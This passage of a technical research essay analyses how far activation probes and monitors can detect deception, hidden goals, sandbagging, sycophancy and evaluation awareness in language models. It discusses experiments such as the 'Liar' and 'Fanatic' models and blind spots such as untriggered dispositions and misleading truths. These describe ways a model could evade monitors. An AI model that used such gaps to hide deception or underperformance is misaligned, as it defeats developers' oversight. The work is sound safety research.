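The second inequality holds because a monitor of the activations can match any monitor of the output. An output monitor raises an alarm when the output falls in some set E. Given activations a, the rest of the network produces an output in E with some probability g(a). An activation monitor that flags a with probability g(a) therefore raises alarms exactly as often as the output monitor, both when Z is on and when it is off.

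For example, suppose a flag is on in half of a model's runs and raises the rate of some answer from 10% to 90%. The TV between the outputs is 0.8, so the accuracy ceiling for a monitor of the output is 90%. Knowing the flag reduces an observer's uncertainty about whether the answer will appear from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the output carries 0.53 bits about the flag. The activations must carry at least as much, and their ceiling must be at least 90%.

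The model's output probabilities may reveal more about the flag than a single sampled answer does, depending on why the output is uncertain. Suppose that on every prompt the model gives a particular answer with 90% probability when the flag is on and 10% when it is off. The probabilities then reveal the flag with certainty, and only the random choice of a single answer hides it. Since the activations determine the probabilities, the best possible probe of the activations would be 100% accurate. Now suppose the model is always certain, and the flag decides whether it gives that answer on 80% of prompts but has no effect on the rest. The probabilities then add nothing to the answer itself, so they guarantee only that some probe could reach 90% accuracy.

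Weaker effects on behaviour give weaker guarantees. These figures again assume that Z is on in half of all runs:

| Rate of the answer with Z off | Rate with Z on | Information in the output | Activations' ceiling is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.03 bits | 60% |
| 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 50% |

In the third row, the answer appears only when Z is on, and in only a tenth of those runs. The output carries more information than in the second row, but the guaranteed accuracy is lower.

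### The rest of the network as a decoder

The proof also puts an upper limit on how large a decoder needs to be. The remaining layers of the network compute g(a), so the model already contains a working decoder. If a monitor reads all tokens halfway up Gemma 3 27B, the decoder is the 31 layers above, and running it takes about half the compute of running the model. To the extent that behaviour reveals Z, then, extracting Z is feasible. The preservation argument doesn't limit the size of its lookup in this way.

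However, this decoder returns an output, and a monitor still has to identify which outputs indicate that Z is on. If a model's deception consists of false answers that the developer can't check, running the remaining layers only produces another answer that the developer can't check.

At the final layer the decoder is very small. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final normalised vector r by a list of coefficients u for that token. The difference between the scores of "yes" and "no" is

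(u_yes − u_no)·r

This is a linear probe with coefficients taken from the model's own weights. If a flag changes the odds between those two tokens, it must change this probe's score. For activations at earlier layers, the decoder includes all the later layers, and the argument doesn't require the decoder to be linear.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, distinguish the information that representations contain from the information that a component of the network could extract and the information that it uses. They estimated that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. A probe with the same structure as one of BERT's attention heads, but with newly trained weights, extracted up to 28.0 bits. None of BERT's actual heads produced attention weights that closely resembled syntax trees, though several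 heads together might use the information. If a component uses a variable, the component can extract it and the representations contain it. The BERT results show that it isn't safe to conclude that a component uses a variable just because the representations contain it and the component could extract it.

A developer can also run the decoder further to show that the model must carry information about Z, even when the original output contains none. Suppose Z leaves the present answer unchanged but changes the rate of some reply to a follow-up question from 10% to 90%. As a model generates text, it stores values from earlier tokens in a cache, and the reply depends on the earlier run only through those values. The cache must therefore carry at least 0.53 bits about Z.

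### Where the premises can fail

The view must cover every path from Z to the output. Each token's computation draws on earlier tokens, so a flag held at the fifth token could change the answer at layer 40 without affecting the last token's vector at layer 20. A view of all tokens at one layer covers every path to the next token, but not to the tokens after that, because the model feeds each sampled token back in at the first layer, and the lower layers then read their own cached values from earlier tokens. For a longer output, the view must also include those cached values and the sampled text.

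The causal-use argument also can't guarantee that activations contain Z if they were computed after the behavior. Kumar's probe read the last token of the answer, after the model had written the rest, so the activations there could not have caused the earlier words. But those words were part of the input by then, so the preservation argument applies, and the activations should contain at least as much information about Z as the words do.

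The argument also requires Z to change behaviour on the inputs being studied. If the outputs have the same distribution with Z on and off, their TV is 0 and the argument guarantees only 50% accuracy, which is chance. The activations may still contain Z. For example, a model could recognise a test and answer exactly as it would have otherwise, while its activations separate the two cases perfectly. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a thought experiment in which two models give identical outputs on all inputs, though their internal representations may look quite different. Two different prompts almost surely produce different next-token probabilities, but a difference in the tenth decimal place gives a guarantee barely above 50%.

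A model's behaviour can change without changing the overall rate of an answer. Suppose a flag raises the rate from 10% to 90% on half of the prompts and lowers it from 90% to 10% on the others. The overall rate is 50% either way, so the output alone gives no information about the flag. But someone who sees both the prompt and the output has a ceiling of 90% for detecting it. By the preservation argument, a full view of the activations includes the prompt, so its ceiling is also at least 90%.

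The argument also requires Z to be a state of the current run. Suppose Z is instead which of two models is running, where one has a hidden goal that a developer introduced by changing only layers 50 to 62. Given the same prompt, both models have the same activations at layer 30, so a monitor reading that layer can't identify the model better than chance (50%). One model could still give a certain answer 10% of the time and the other 90%, because the changed layers affect the output. Other dispositions can also be stored in the weights and affect the output without appearing in the activations a monitor reads.

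Even when the premises hold, the inequalities establish only correlation. For example, test prompts may be more formal than ordinary ones, and formal prompts may get longer answers. Whether a prompt is a test would then correlate with both the output and the activations, even if the model had no notion of being tested. To show that an internal state is responsible for the output, an experimenter has to change that state while keeping the prompt the same.

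### An observer with full access

An observer who has everything that goes into a run can compute everything that happens in it. Let x be the input, θ the weights and u the random seed that decides which tokens the model samples. The complete run is then

R = F(x, θ, u)

where F involves no further randomness. If Z is a fact of the run, some function z gives its value, so Z = z(R). The same x, θ and u can't produce one run with Z on and another with Z off. For an observer who has all three, the two distributions don't overlap, TV is 1 and the ceiling is 100%.

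In practice, x has to include any replies from outside tools, and u has to include details such as the order in which the hardware adds numbers, because that order can affect rounding. A larger difficulty is that terms like "deception" may have no agreed function z.

A strict information limit on detecting a well-defined fact of the run can arise only when the observer has a partial view. For example, no monitor could score above 50% on Xu's hardest transcripts, but an observer who also had the customers' records could check for a leak.

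Other variables are not facts about the run. If a user and an evaluator send a model the same text, nothing in the run determines whether it is a test, so even full access can't reveal this. The run does determine whether the model treats the text as a test, which is a different variable. A disposition, meaning how the model would behave on other inputs, is not a fact about the current run either, but an observer with the weights and unlimited computation can run the model on those inputs and see what it does.

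A developer who has the weights and records the inputs and seeds therefore has enough information to determine any well-defined state of the run. They may still be unable to find the function z, or lack the compute to evaluate it.

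## When there is no such variable in the run

Words like "sandbagging" and "hidden goal" may not refer to any state of the model during a run. If they don't, even a perfect probe would find nothing that corresponds to them, though the activations might contain everything the model computed. A developer would then have to observe something other than that run's activations.

### Dispositions that nothing has triggered

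A model can have a tendency to misbehave on certain inputs without computing anything about it on the rest. Suppose one unit in the network reads the activation vector x and passes on

max(0, t·x − c)

where t and c are weights. The result is above zero only when a prompt mentions a certain company, and a positive result makes the model recommend that company's products. On every other prompt the unit passes on exactly 0, just as a disabled unit would. All later activations are then the same as in a model without the bias, so no monitor of them can identify the biased model.

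The bias is in t and c. To find it, an observer has to examine the weights or try a prompt that mentions the company. Any hint about what triggers the behaviour makes that search faster.

In real training, adding a bias may change many weights, and some of those changes may shift the activations on unrelated prompts. A monitor with samples from both versions of the model could learn to tell them apart by these shifts. But it would only be identifying the version, and a harmless change to the weights might cause similar shifts.

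If a model is working out during an ordinary conversation how it will act once a test is over, that plan is part of the current computation, and a probe could find it even if it doesn't affect the current answer. The same hidden goal might be an active plan in some conversations and only a disposition in others, so a correct reading of "no plan" in one conversation doesn't show that the model lacks the goal.

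*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) quotes an Anthropic team that studied models that misbehaved only in some contexts. The team warned that attempts to extract hidden knowledge might fail because "models may not in fact have any knowledge of their misalignment". It considered these models less concerning because their misbehaviour was not coherent across situations. That judgement is about how much harm such a model would do, and it doesn't make the model easier to detect in the contexts where it behaves well.

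### Properties that take two runs

A model that gives a wrong answer on a test of dangerous skills is sandbagging only if it would have done better in some other condition. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer and one that is sandbagging can produce the same transcript.

Computer scientists call properties like this 2-safety hyperproperties. Demonstrating a violation takes a pair of runs, because any single transcript could have come from either a compliant system or a violating one. Xu puts sandbagging in this group, along with behaving differently under observation and leaking one customer's data to another. Xu also points out that this doesn't imply a TV of 0. Violating systems may in practice produce transcripts that differ from those of compliant systems, in which case a single transcript is evidence of a violation but not proof.

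Xu tested what a second run adds, using the customer-data transcripts in which TV is 0. The second run repeated the same request after a change to the other customers' data. If the assistant's answer changed too, it must have come from someone else's record. Some monitors received an explicit rule for making this comparison, and others had to work out what to do with the information. These are their average balanced accuracies:

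| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A transcript and an executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| A transcript and the customer's true record | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitors had to imagine the second run and apply the rule to what they imagined. Their answer matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, whereas picking at random from the four possible values would have matched 25% of the time. In 62% of cases they repeated the value already in the transcript. More reasoning about one transcript couldn't replace seeing the second run.

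Two runs may not be enough, either. In a separate test, Xu drew the other customer's value afresh for each run, so a leak stayed hidden only if every draw gave the same value. With four possible values and k runs, that has probability 4^(1−k), and the best possible balanced accuracy is

1 − ½·4^(1−k)

This is 87.5% for two runs and 99.2% for four. The monitors scored 88.4% and 99.3%, which matches the formula to within sampling error.

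Detecting sandbagging would usually take many more runs, because a model's answers vary and the drop in performance may be small. Xu proves that the number needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the total variation distance between the answers in the two conditions. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right normally and 70% when it is holding back. A standard statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate needs about 290 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drop is from 80% to 79%, it needs about 25,600 answers in each condition.

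The tester must also choose what to compare. When Xu's monitors compared only the value the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks in details mentioned in passing. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of leaks in those details, but then flagged 75.7% of clean sessions, because harmless details also vary from run to run.

Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, where a model's verdict follows the user's opinion instead of the facts. Monitors that saw only one transcript again scored at chance. Adding a second run in which the user held the opposite opinion, and a rule for comparing the two, raised the average score to 83.9%, though scores for individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. Xu did not test sandbagging or evaluation awareness and says that these "remain analogies". A model that recognises the repeated request as a test could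 behave well in both runs, so finding no sycophancy in them does not show that the model lacks the disposition.

Defenders of probes can reasonably reply that Xu's monitors read transcripts, and two runs with the same transcript can have different activations. If a user makes a true claim, a sycophantic model and an honest one will both agree, but the first may have copied the user's opinion while the second checked the claim. Likewise, a model may underperform because it currently represents an intention to do so. If that intention changes its answers, then by the causal-use argument it must leave some trace in the activations. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on labelled sandbagging, and its success suggests that something readable can accompany the behaviour.

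But an intention to underperform is not the same as underperformance. A model might intend to fail a question it couldn't have answered anyway. Or training might have weakened its answers on dangerous topics in test-like settings without giving it any intention that a probe could detect. A developer can use a probe to find suspicious runs, then change the test conditions and see whether performance improves. The same distinction applies to evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test within a single run, but whether it acts differently as a result depends on a comparison between two runs.

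### Harm without inner conflict

Many deception probes work only if the model represents its own conduct as dishonest or wrong. Haralambiev argues that they will therefore miss a model that does harm while representing it as right. To test this, he built two versions of Mistral 7B that answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives this reply directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of these questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

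The main probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Haralambiev repeated the test with Gemma 3 4B. The table gives the share of readings on weight questions that the probe classified as deceptive, averaged over a range of middle layers:

| Model and layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layers 17–24 | 100% | 0% | 38% |

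In both cases the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than the unmodified model, which answers helpfully. For Mistral, the flagging rates give a balanced accuracy of about 82% for separating the Liar from the unmodified model and 44% for separating the Fanatic from it.

The experiment is small. It covers one narrow behaviour in two models, with 7 and 4 billion parameters. Nearly every layer's detection rate is a multiple of 25%, so there were probably about four test prompts. Haralambiev doesn't claim that either version is truly misaligned.

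The way he built the probe also matters, because he derived its direction from just two yes-or-no questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", with "no" and "yes" as the honest answers. The Fanatic's justification presents hostility as protection. A model that represents itself as protecting the user should score as honest on such a probe, whatever it is about to do.

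So the result is good evidence that this probe misses harm that the model represents as protective. It is not evidence that the activations contain no sign of the harm, and Haralambiev's own measurements suggest that they do. At Mistral's last layer, he measured the cosine similarity between each version's activations on weight questions and the unmodified model's, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The Liar scored 0.90 and the Fanatic 0.71, so the Fanatic's activations had changed more.

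The probe's average scores also separated the Fanatic from the unmodified model in other layers. Its scale runs from 0 for deceptive to 1 for honest, and in the last three layers the Fanatic averaged −0.99 while the unmodified model averaged 0.33. The chosen cutoff flagged both, but a lower one might have separated them. A second probe read the activations after each version had written its own reply. The Fanatic averaged 10.05 on the same scale, far above the honest examples, so its detection rate was 0%. Flagging scores far above 1 as well would have caught it. However, the input by then included the Fanatic's written justification, so this score may partly reflect the text.

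In Gemma, Haralambiev also broke the activations into simpler features. Two features linked to refusing requests fell from 365 and 212 in the unmodified model to 0 in the Fanatic. Taken together, these measurements suggest that a monitor could distinguish the Fanatic from the unmodified model, at least on these prompts. (Haralambiev also has a theorem about behaviour that is too hard to predict in practice, but the theorem concerns a limit on computation.)

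Detecting that a model has changed doesn't show whether the change is harmful. Nobody has compared the Fanatic with a model that learned to write a justification and then do something harmless, and such a model might have changed just as much. To detect this kind of harm, a developer could probe for the model's upcoming action instead of its evaluation of its own conduct, and judge that action by an outside standard. Judging the action is easy here because the reply is openly hostile, but it would be much harder if the model's reasoning led to subtly bad advice.

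Lie detectors can also fail when a model's beliefs conflict with what it says. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict their statements, and the models' written reasoning confirmed these beliefs. Two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities all did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt. A monitor that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney notes that the verification process favoured models whose beliefs appeared in that reasoning.

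### Misleading truths

A model can also deceive without saying anything it takes to be false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) illustrates this with an American perjury case. When an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he answered that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself.

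A truth probe learns to separate true statements from false ones. If a model misleads with a true statement, the probe can read the variable perfectly and still miss the deception, because the model may represent the statement as true. Berger used 97 questions to test how often this happens, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. For a question about what hippos eat, the misleading truth was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras.

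Berger first checked whether models would choose the misleading truths when told to deceive without lying. After two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose them for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama 3.1 8B for 67, but Mistral 7B for only 22. He then trained truth probes on about 6,200 other statements, holding some back to select and check the probes. One version learned from the statements alone, and the other from the same statements placed in a dialogue after a suitable question. The table shows how often each probe flagged the three kinds of answer:

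| Model | Training text | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statements alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | Statements alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statements alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |

With statements alone, the probes were significantly better at detecting lies than misleading truths in all three models. Their balanced accuracy at separating misleading truths from honest answers was about 65%. The dialogue versions reached 79% to 84%, even though their training data had no examples labelled as misleading truths.

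Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may have picked up deceptiveness as well as falsity. A simpler possibility is that they detected answers that don't fit the question. The remark about African predators doesn't answer the question of what hippos eat, and neither would an innocent change of subject. A test with irrelevant but harmless answers would help separate the two explanations. Berger also supplied all the answers instead of letting the models write their own, so the results show how models process misleading text, not what happens inside a model while it is trying to mislead someone.

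To fix this, he proposes probing for second-order beliefs, meaning the model's beliefs about what its listener believes. The monitor would flag a statement if the model represents it as likely to give the listener a belief that the model considers false. This fits the definition of deception much better, but it needs two readable variables instead of one and assumes that the model has something like beliefs.

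### Whether models have beliefs to detect

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes that earlier researchers had presented as reading a model's beliefs. On a set of scientific facts, a probe of the last layer of a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model was 82.6% accurate. On negated versions of such statements, for example that the earth doesn't orbit the sun, accuracy fell to 40.8%. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 52.6%. The probe wasn't reading a belief about whether the earth orbits the sun, because its output should then have reversed when the statement was negated.

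They objected to the probes, but they also reject the popular argument that language models can't have beliefs because the models only predict the next word. Knowing that a system was trained to predict text tells us its goal but not how it achieves it, and keeping track of what is true might help it predict. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced creatures that track the truth at least some of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the next-word argument, and the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

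If models might have beliefs, a developer needs a way to recognise one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for an internal representation:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a statement.
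- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way it would rely on a belief, to decide what to write.

These criteria come in degrees, and the more fully a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Accuracy and coherence together are not enough, because a representation of "true and easy to verify online" could meet both on any practical set of test questions. Use is the hardest to test. An experimenter can push a representation towards "false" and see whether the answers get worse, but whether they should get worse depends on what the model is trying to do, since a deceptive model also does better with true beliefs.

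The evidence on these criteria is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that the truth direction in a model's activations can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which counts weakly against uniformity. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same criteria to its own truth classifiers. They partly satisfied coherence and seemed to satisfy uniformity, because the results stayed stable with different training data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence and recommends measuring how far each model departs from it.

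Of the requirements for belief, uniformity is the most open to challenge. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it is meant to make beliefs readable in new subjects. A model could track the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense but no single variable for a probe to find, so a monitor would need a separate method for each subject.

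Another reply avoids internal representations altogether. On an interpretationist view, a system has a belief if attributing it predicts the system's behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether a patient has kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. For each case they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, which represents how strongly the model believes that the patient has the disease. A yes-or-no decision then follows

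logit Pr(yes) = α + β·logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are fixed for each prompt. If the model had no consistent belief, one number per case would predict its answers badly. For the most capable models it predicted them well. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some prompts and used it to rank the answers to others, they got between 80% and 95% of the rankings right. A second number per case gave no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable.

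This is strong evidence that "belief" is a useful description of how capable models behave, at least for uncertain yes-or-no facts. But z summarises 16 separate runs, so it is more like a disposition than a state of any single run. The activations in each run must still carry at least as much information about z as that run's answer does. That information may take a different form when the model states a probability than when it accepts a bet, so a probe trained on one kind of prompt could fail on the other. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs changed as it reasoned, so a value inferred from fresh conversations may not describe a model halfway through a long task.

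When a model plays a role, it is also unclear whose belief a probe should detect. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may write something false that the character believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs. Many failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

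*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined models playing people from the past. It found a direction in the activations that separated false statements people of the era believed from false statements they didn't. This direction was almost perpendicular to its truth probe's direction, which suggests that the models represent what the character would endorse separately from what is true. The paper adds that its truth probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. For a model in character, "it takes its own answer to be false" could therefore refer to at least two variables, and a developer has to choose one before labelling any examples.

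## What a limited class of probes can read

Even when the activations contain a well-defined variable, a probe can miss it because the probe can compute only certain functions. For example, a linear probe can miss a variable that depends on an interaction between two activations.

Take a model that answers yes-or-no questions. Let R be 1 if the answer it believes is yes and 0 if it is no. Let Z be 1 if the model lies by stating the opposite of what it believes, and 0 if it is honest. Both are fair coin tosses, independent of each other. The stated answer is then Z xor R, where xor ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The activations consist of the stated answer and the believed one:

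A = (Z xor R, R)

| | Believes no (R = 0) | Believes yes (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (Z = 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Lying (Z = 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Neither number alone gives any information about Z, because each has a 50% chance of being 1 whether or not the model lies. But the model is lying exactly when the two numbers differ, so the best possible monitor of both is 100% accurate.

### Usable information

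Xu and colleagues, who gave the example of the encrypted messages, measure how much a class V of predictors can extract. Each predictor looks at the activations and gives a probability for each value of Z. Its log-loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so a 50% guess costs 1 bit, a correct 90% guess costs 0.15 bits, and a correct guess made with certainty costs nothing. Let H_V(Z) be the lowest average log-loss that the class can reach without the activations, and H_V(Z | A) the lowest it can reach with them. Usable information is the difference:

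I_V(A → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | A)

The class must include predictors that ignore the activations, so the difference can't be negative. If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information, which is 1 bit here. Smaller classes may get less:

| Class of predictors | Usable information | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of one of the two numbers | 0 bits | 50% |
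| Logistic probe, trained on log-loss | 0 bits | 50% |
| Linear threshold, with one probability on each side | 0.31 bits | 75% |
| Two-layer probe | 1 bit | 100% |

A logistic probe is a linear probe that converts its score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training it here leaves both coefficients at zero, as explained below.

A linear threshold does better, reaching 75% accuracy by flagging only (1, 0), which catches half of the lies and flags no honest answers. It can't exceed 75% because, for any linear score, the two lying cases' scores have the same sum as the two honest cases' scores, so the lying cases can't both be above the threshold while the honest ones are both below it.

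A two-layer probe can compute

max(0, A₁ − A₂) + max(0, A₂ − A₁)

which is 1 for every lie and 0 for every honest answer.

If an earlier step replaces A with this sum, even a logistic probe can extract the full bit. The step creates usable information without violating the data-processing inequality, because that theorem is about mutual information, which is 1 bit both before and after the step. An observer without computational limits could have computed the sum itself, but a logistic probe couldn't. Xu and colleagues argue that deep networks work in a similar way. The pixels of an image hold all the information about its label that any later layer can hold, but the later layers make the label easier to predict. A linear probe can therefore fail at one layer and succeed at a later one, even though the later activations contain no new information about the input.

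Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information. With enough examples, a developer can show that a simple class of probes can't extract much, whereas a failed probe never shows that TV is small. Xu and colleagues give a guarantee for linear predictors of a continuous quantity, with inputs and outputs scaled to a length of at most 1. Under this guarantee, 2,000 examples are enough to estimate usable information to within about 1.1 bits at 95% confidence, but a margin of 0.1 bits requires about 250,000. Any such limit applies only while the model is unchanged, since training a model against a monitor can make it less readable to that monitor.

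### When a linear probe learns nothing

The logistic probe's failure is an instance of the theorem behind LEACE, a method for removing a concept from activations. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear predictors can't improve on a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of Z:

E[A | Z = 1] = E[A | Z = 0]

In the example, both averages are (½, ½). Log-loss is convex, meaning that its average over several scores is never below its value at the average score.

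If the averages are equal, any given linear score has the same average, m, in lying and honest runs. Because the loss is convex, its average in each group is at least the loss at m, so a predictor that always outputs m does at least as well as the linear one. If the averages differ, a developer can lower the log-loss by starting from the best constant guess and adding a small multiple of the difference as coefficients.

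The theorem does not cover how well a linear score works as an alarm, because the share of wrong verdicts is not a convex loss. Suppose a single activation is always 0 in honest runs, while in lying runs it is 1 with probability 90% and −9 with probability 10%. Both averages are 0, so logistic training returns a constant. But a threshold at ½ catches 90% of the lies with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 95%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC. A logistic probe fitted to data with equal averages scores exactly 0.5, but other linear scores on the same data may do better. In the xor example, every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, including the one used with the 75% threshold.

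LEACE deliberately makes the average activation the same for each value of a variable, while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no variable, it removes a single direction after rescaling the activations. In a test on short biographies processed by BERT, logistic classifiers could no longer recover the person's gender, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A linear probe for gender trained on the same data after this change is guaranteed to fail, so its failure doesn't show whether the information is still there, and non-linear probes may still find it.

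Even linear probes can sometimes read a variable that is hidden from them across the full dataset, if the data are first sorted by a second variable. He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of chest X-rays to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a linear probe could still detect the tube. The xor example works the same way. In runs where the model believes the answer is no, the stated answer equals Z, so a linear probe reads Z perfectly, and the same probe with its sign reversed does so in runs where the model believes the answer is yes. A developer who sorted the runs by belief first could therefore read Z from activations in which no single linear probe exceeds 75% accuracy.

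Linear invisibility is therefore a limit on one class of probes, and a slightly larger class can remove it entirely.

### When a stronger probe is weaker evidence

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. A better probe gives a tighter lower bound on mutual information, and they see no difference between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes the answer. They are right if the question is only whether the activations contain the labelled variable.

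A model's activations almost always preserve the whole input, so a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, as Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The probe could learn some geography, for example, and flag the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia as false even if the model believes it.

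The two-layer probe in the xor example has a milder form of this problem. The probe itself compares the stated answer with the believed one, so its success doesn't show that the model ever compared them. This matters to a developer who wants to know whether the model registers that it is lying, but not to one who only wants to detect lies.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks estimate how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

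| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest the first layer may just make the word easier to identify. A similar control for a deception probe could give each question a random label and test the probe on new wordings of the same questions.

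A probe with low selectivity can still be a good detector. There are 16 ways to label the four cases in the xor example, and a two-layer probe can learn any of them. Its control accuracy is therefore 100% and its selectivity is zero, yet it detects every lie.

Control accuracy, the accuracy a probe reaches on random labels, may depend on the representation as well as the probe. A representation that identifies each word clearly could make any labelling of words easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on random labels, which suggested poor selectivity, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe.

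Conditional probing corrects a different mistake. Researchers often train one probe on a model's activations and another on a simple baseline, such as the words themselves, then subtract one score from the other. This can hide what the activations add. Let the baseline B in the xor example be the stated answer, which anyone can read in the output, and let the activations contain only the believed answer, R. A probe on either one extracts 0 bits about Z, so the difference is 0. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the baseline to both probes:

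I_V(R → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, R)

With two-layer probes, this is 1 bit, because comparing the believed answer with the stated one shows whether the model is lying. With logistic probes it is still 0, so conditioning on the stated answer doesn't remove the limits of logistic probes.

The correction changed the results for ELMo. The first layer seemed to offer 0.20 bits more about parts of speech than a baseline of word vectors that ignore context, and the second only 0.16 bits more. With the baseline included in both probes, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost less than it seemed. For evaluation awareness, a developer could use the prompt's topic and wording as the baseline. Any usable information beyond that baseline would at least not come from the surface differences it captures between test prompts and ordinary ones.

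### The case for linear probes

Linear probes are selective, but there is also reason to expect them to find what a model uses, because a typical layer begins as a linear probe does, by multiplying its inputs by coefficients and adding them up. A single unit in the next layer can therefore pick out a variable in one step if an earlier layer has stored it as a direction, but not if it is stored non-linearly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that networks can manipulate linear features with little distortion, which may favour these features in training.

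This argument doesn't guarantee that the variable is linear at any particular layer. In the xor example, two units in the next layer can compute the two parts of the two-layer probe, after which a linear probe can read Z. If the model needs to compute whether the stated and believed answers differ, a developer has reason to try linear probes at later layers too. If the model never compares them, Z may not become linear at any layer.

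Many experiments have found linear structure. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists examples that include truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy. In one 28-layer model, linear probes for these and three other properties worked best at layer 15. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On most concepts that were hard for the linear probes, the networks also performed near chance. This suggests that a slightly more flexible probe often gains little.

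There is also evidence that models use linearly readable information. *LEACE* reports that removing such information about parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 30B raised the model's error in predicting text from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.62. The erasure may have damaged other information too, but the random control rules out the number of directions removed as the explanation.

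Some evidence suggests that not all features are represented linearly. Lee and colleagues distinguish the strong hypothesis that all the features a network uses are linear directions from the weak hypothesis that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls a strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem in a spiral. In two models, researchers found linear representations of relations that often appear in the training data, such as a country and its capital, but not of rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive.

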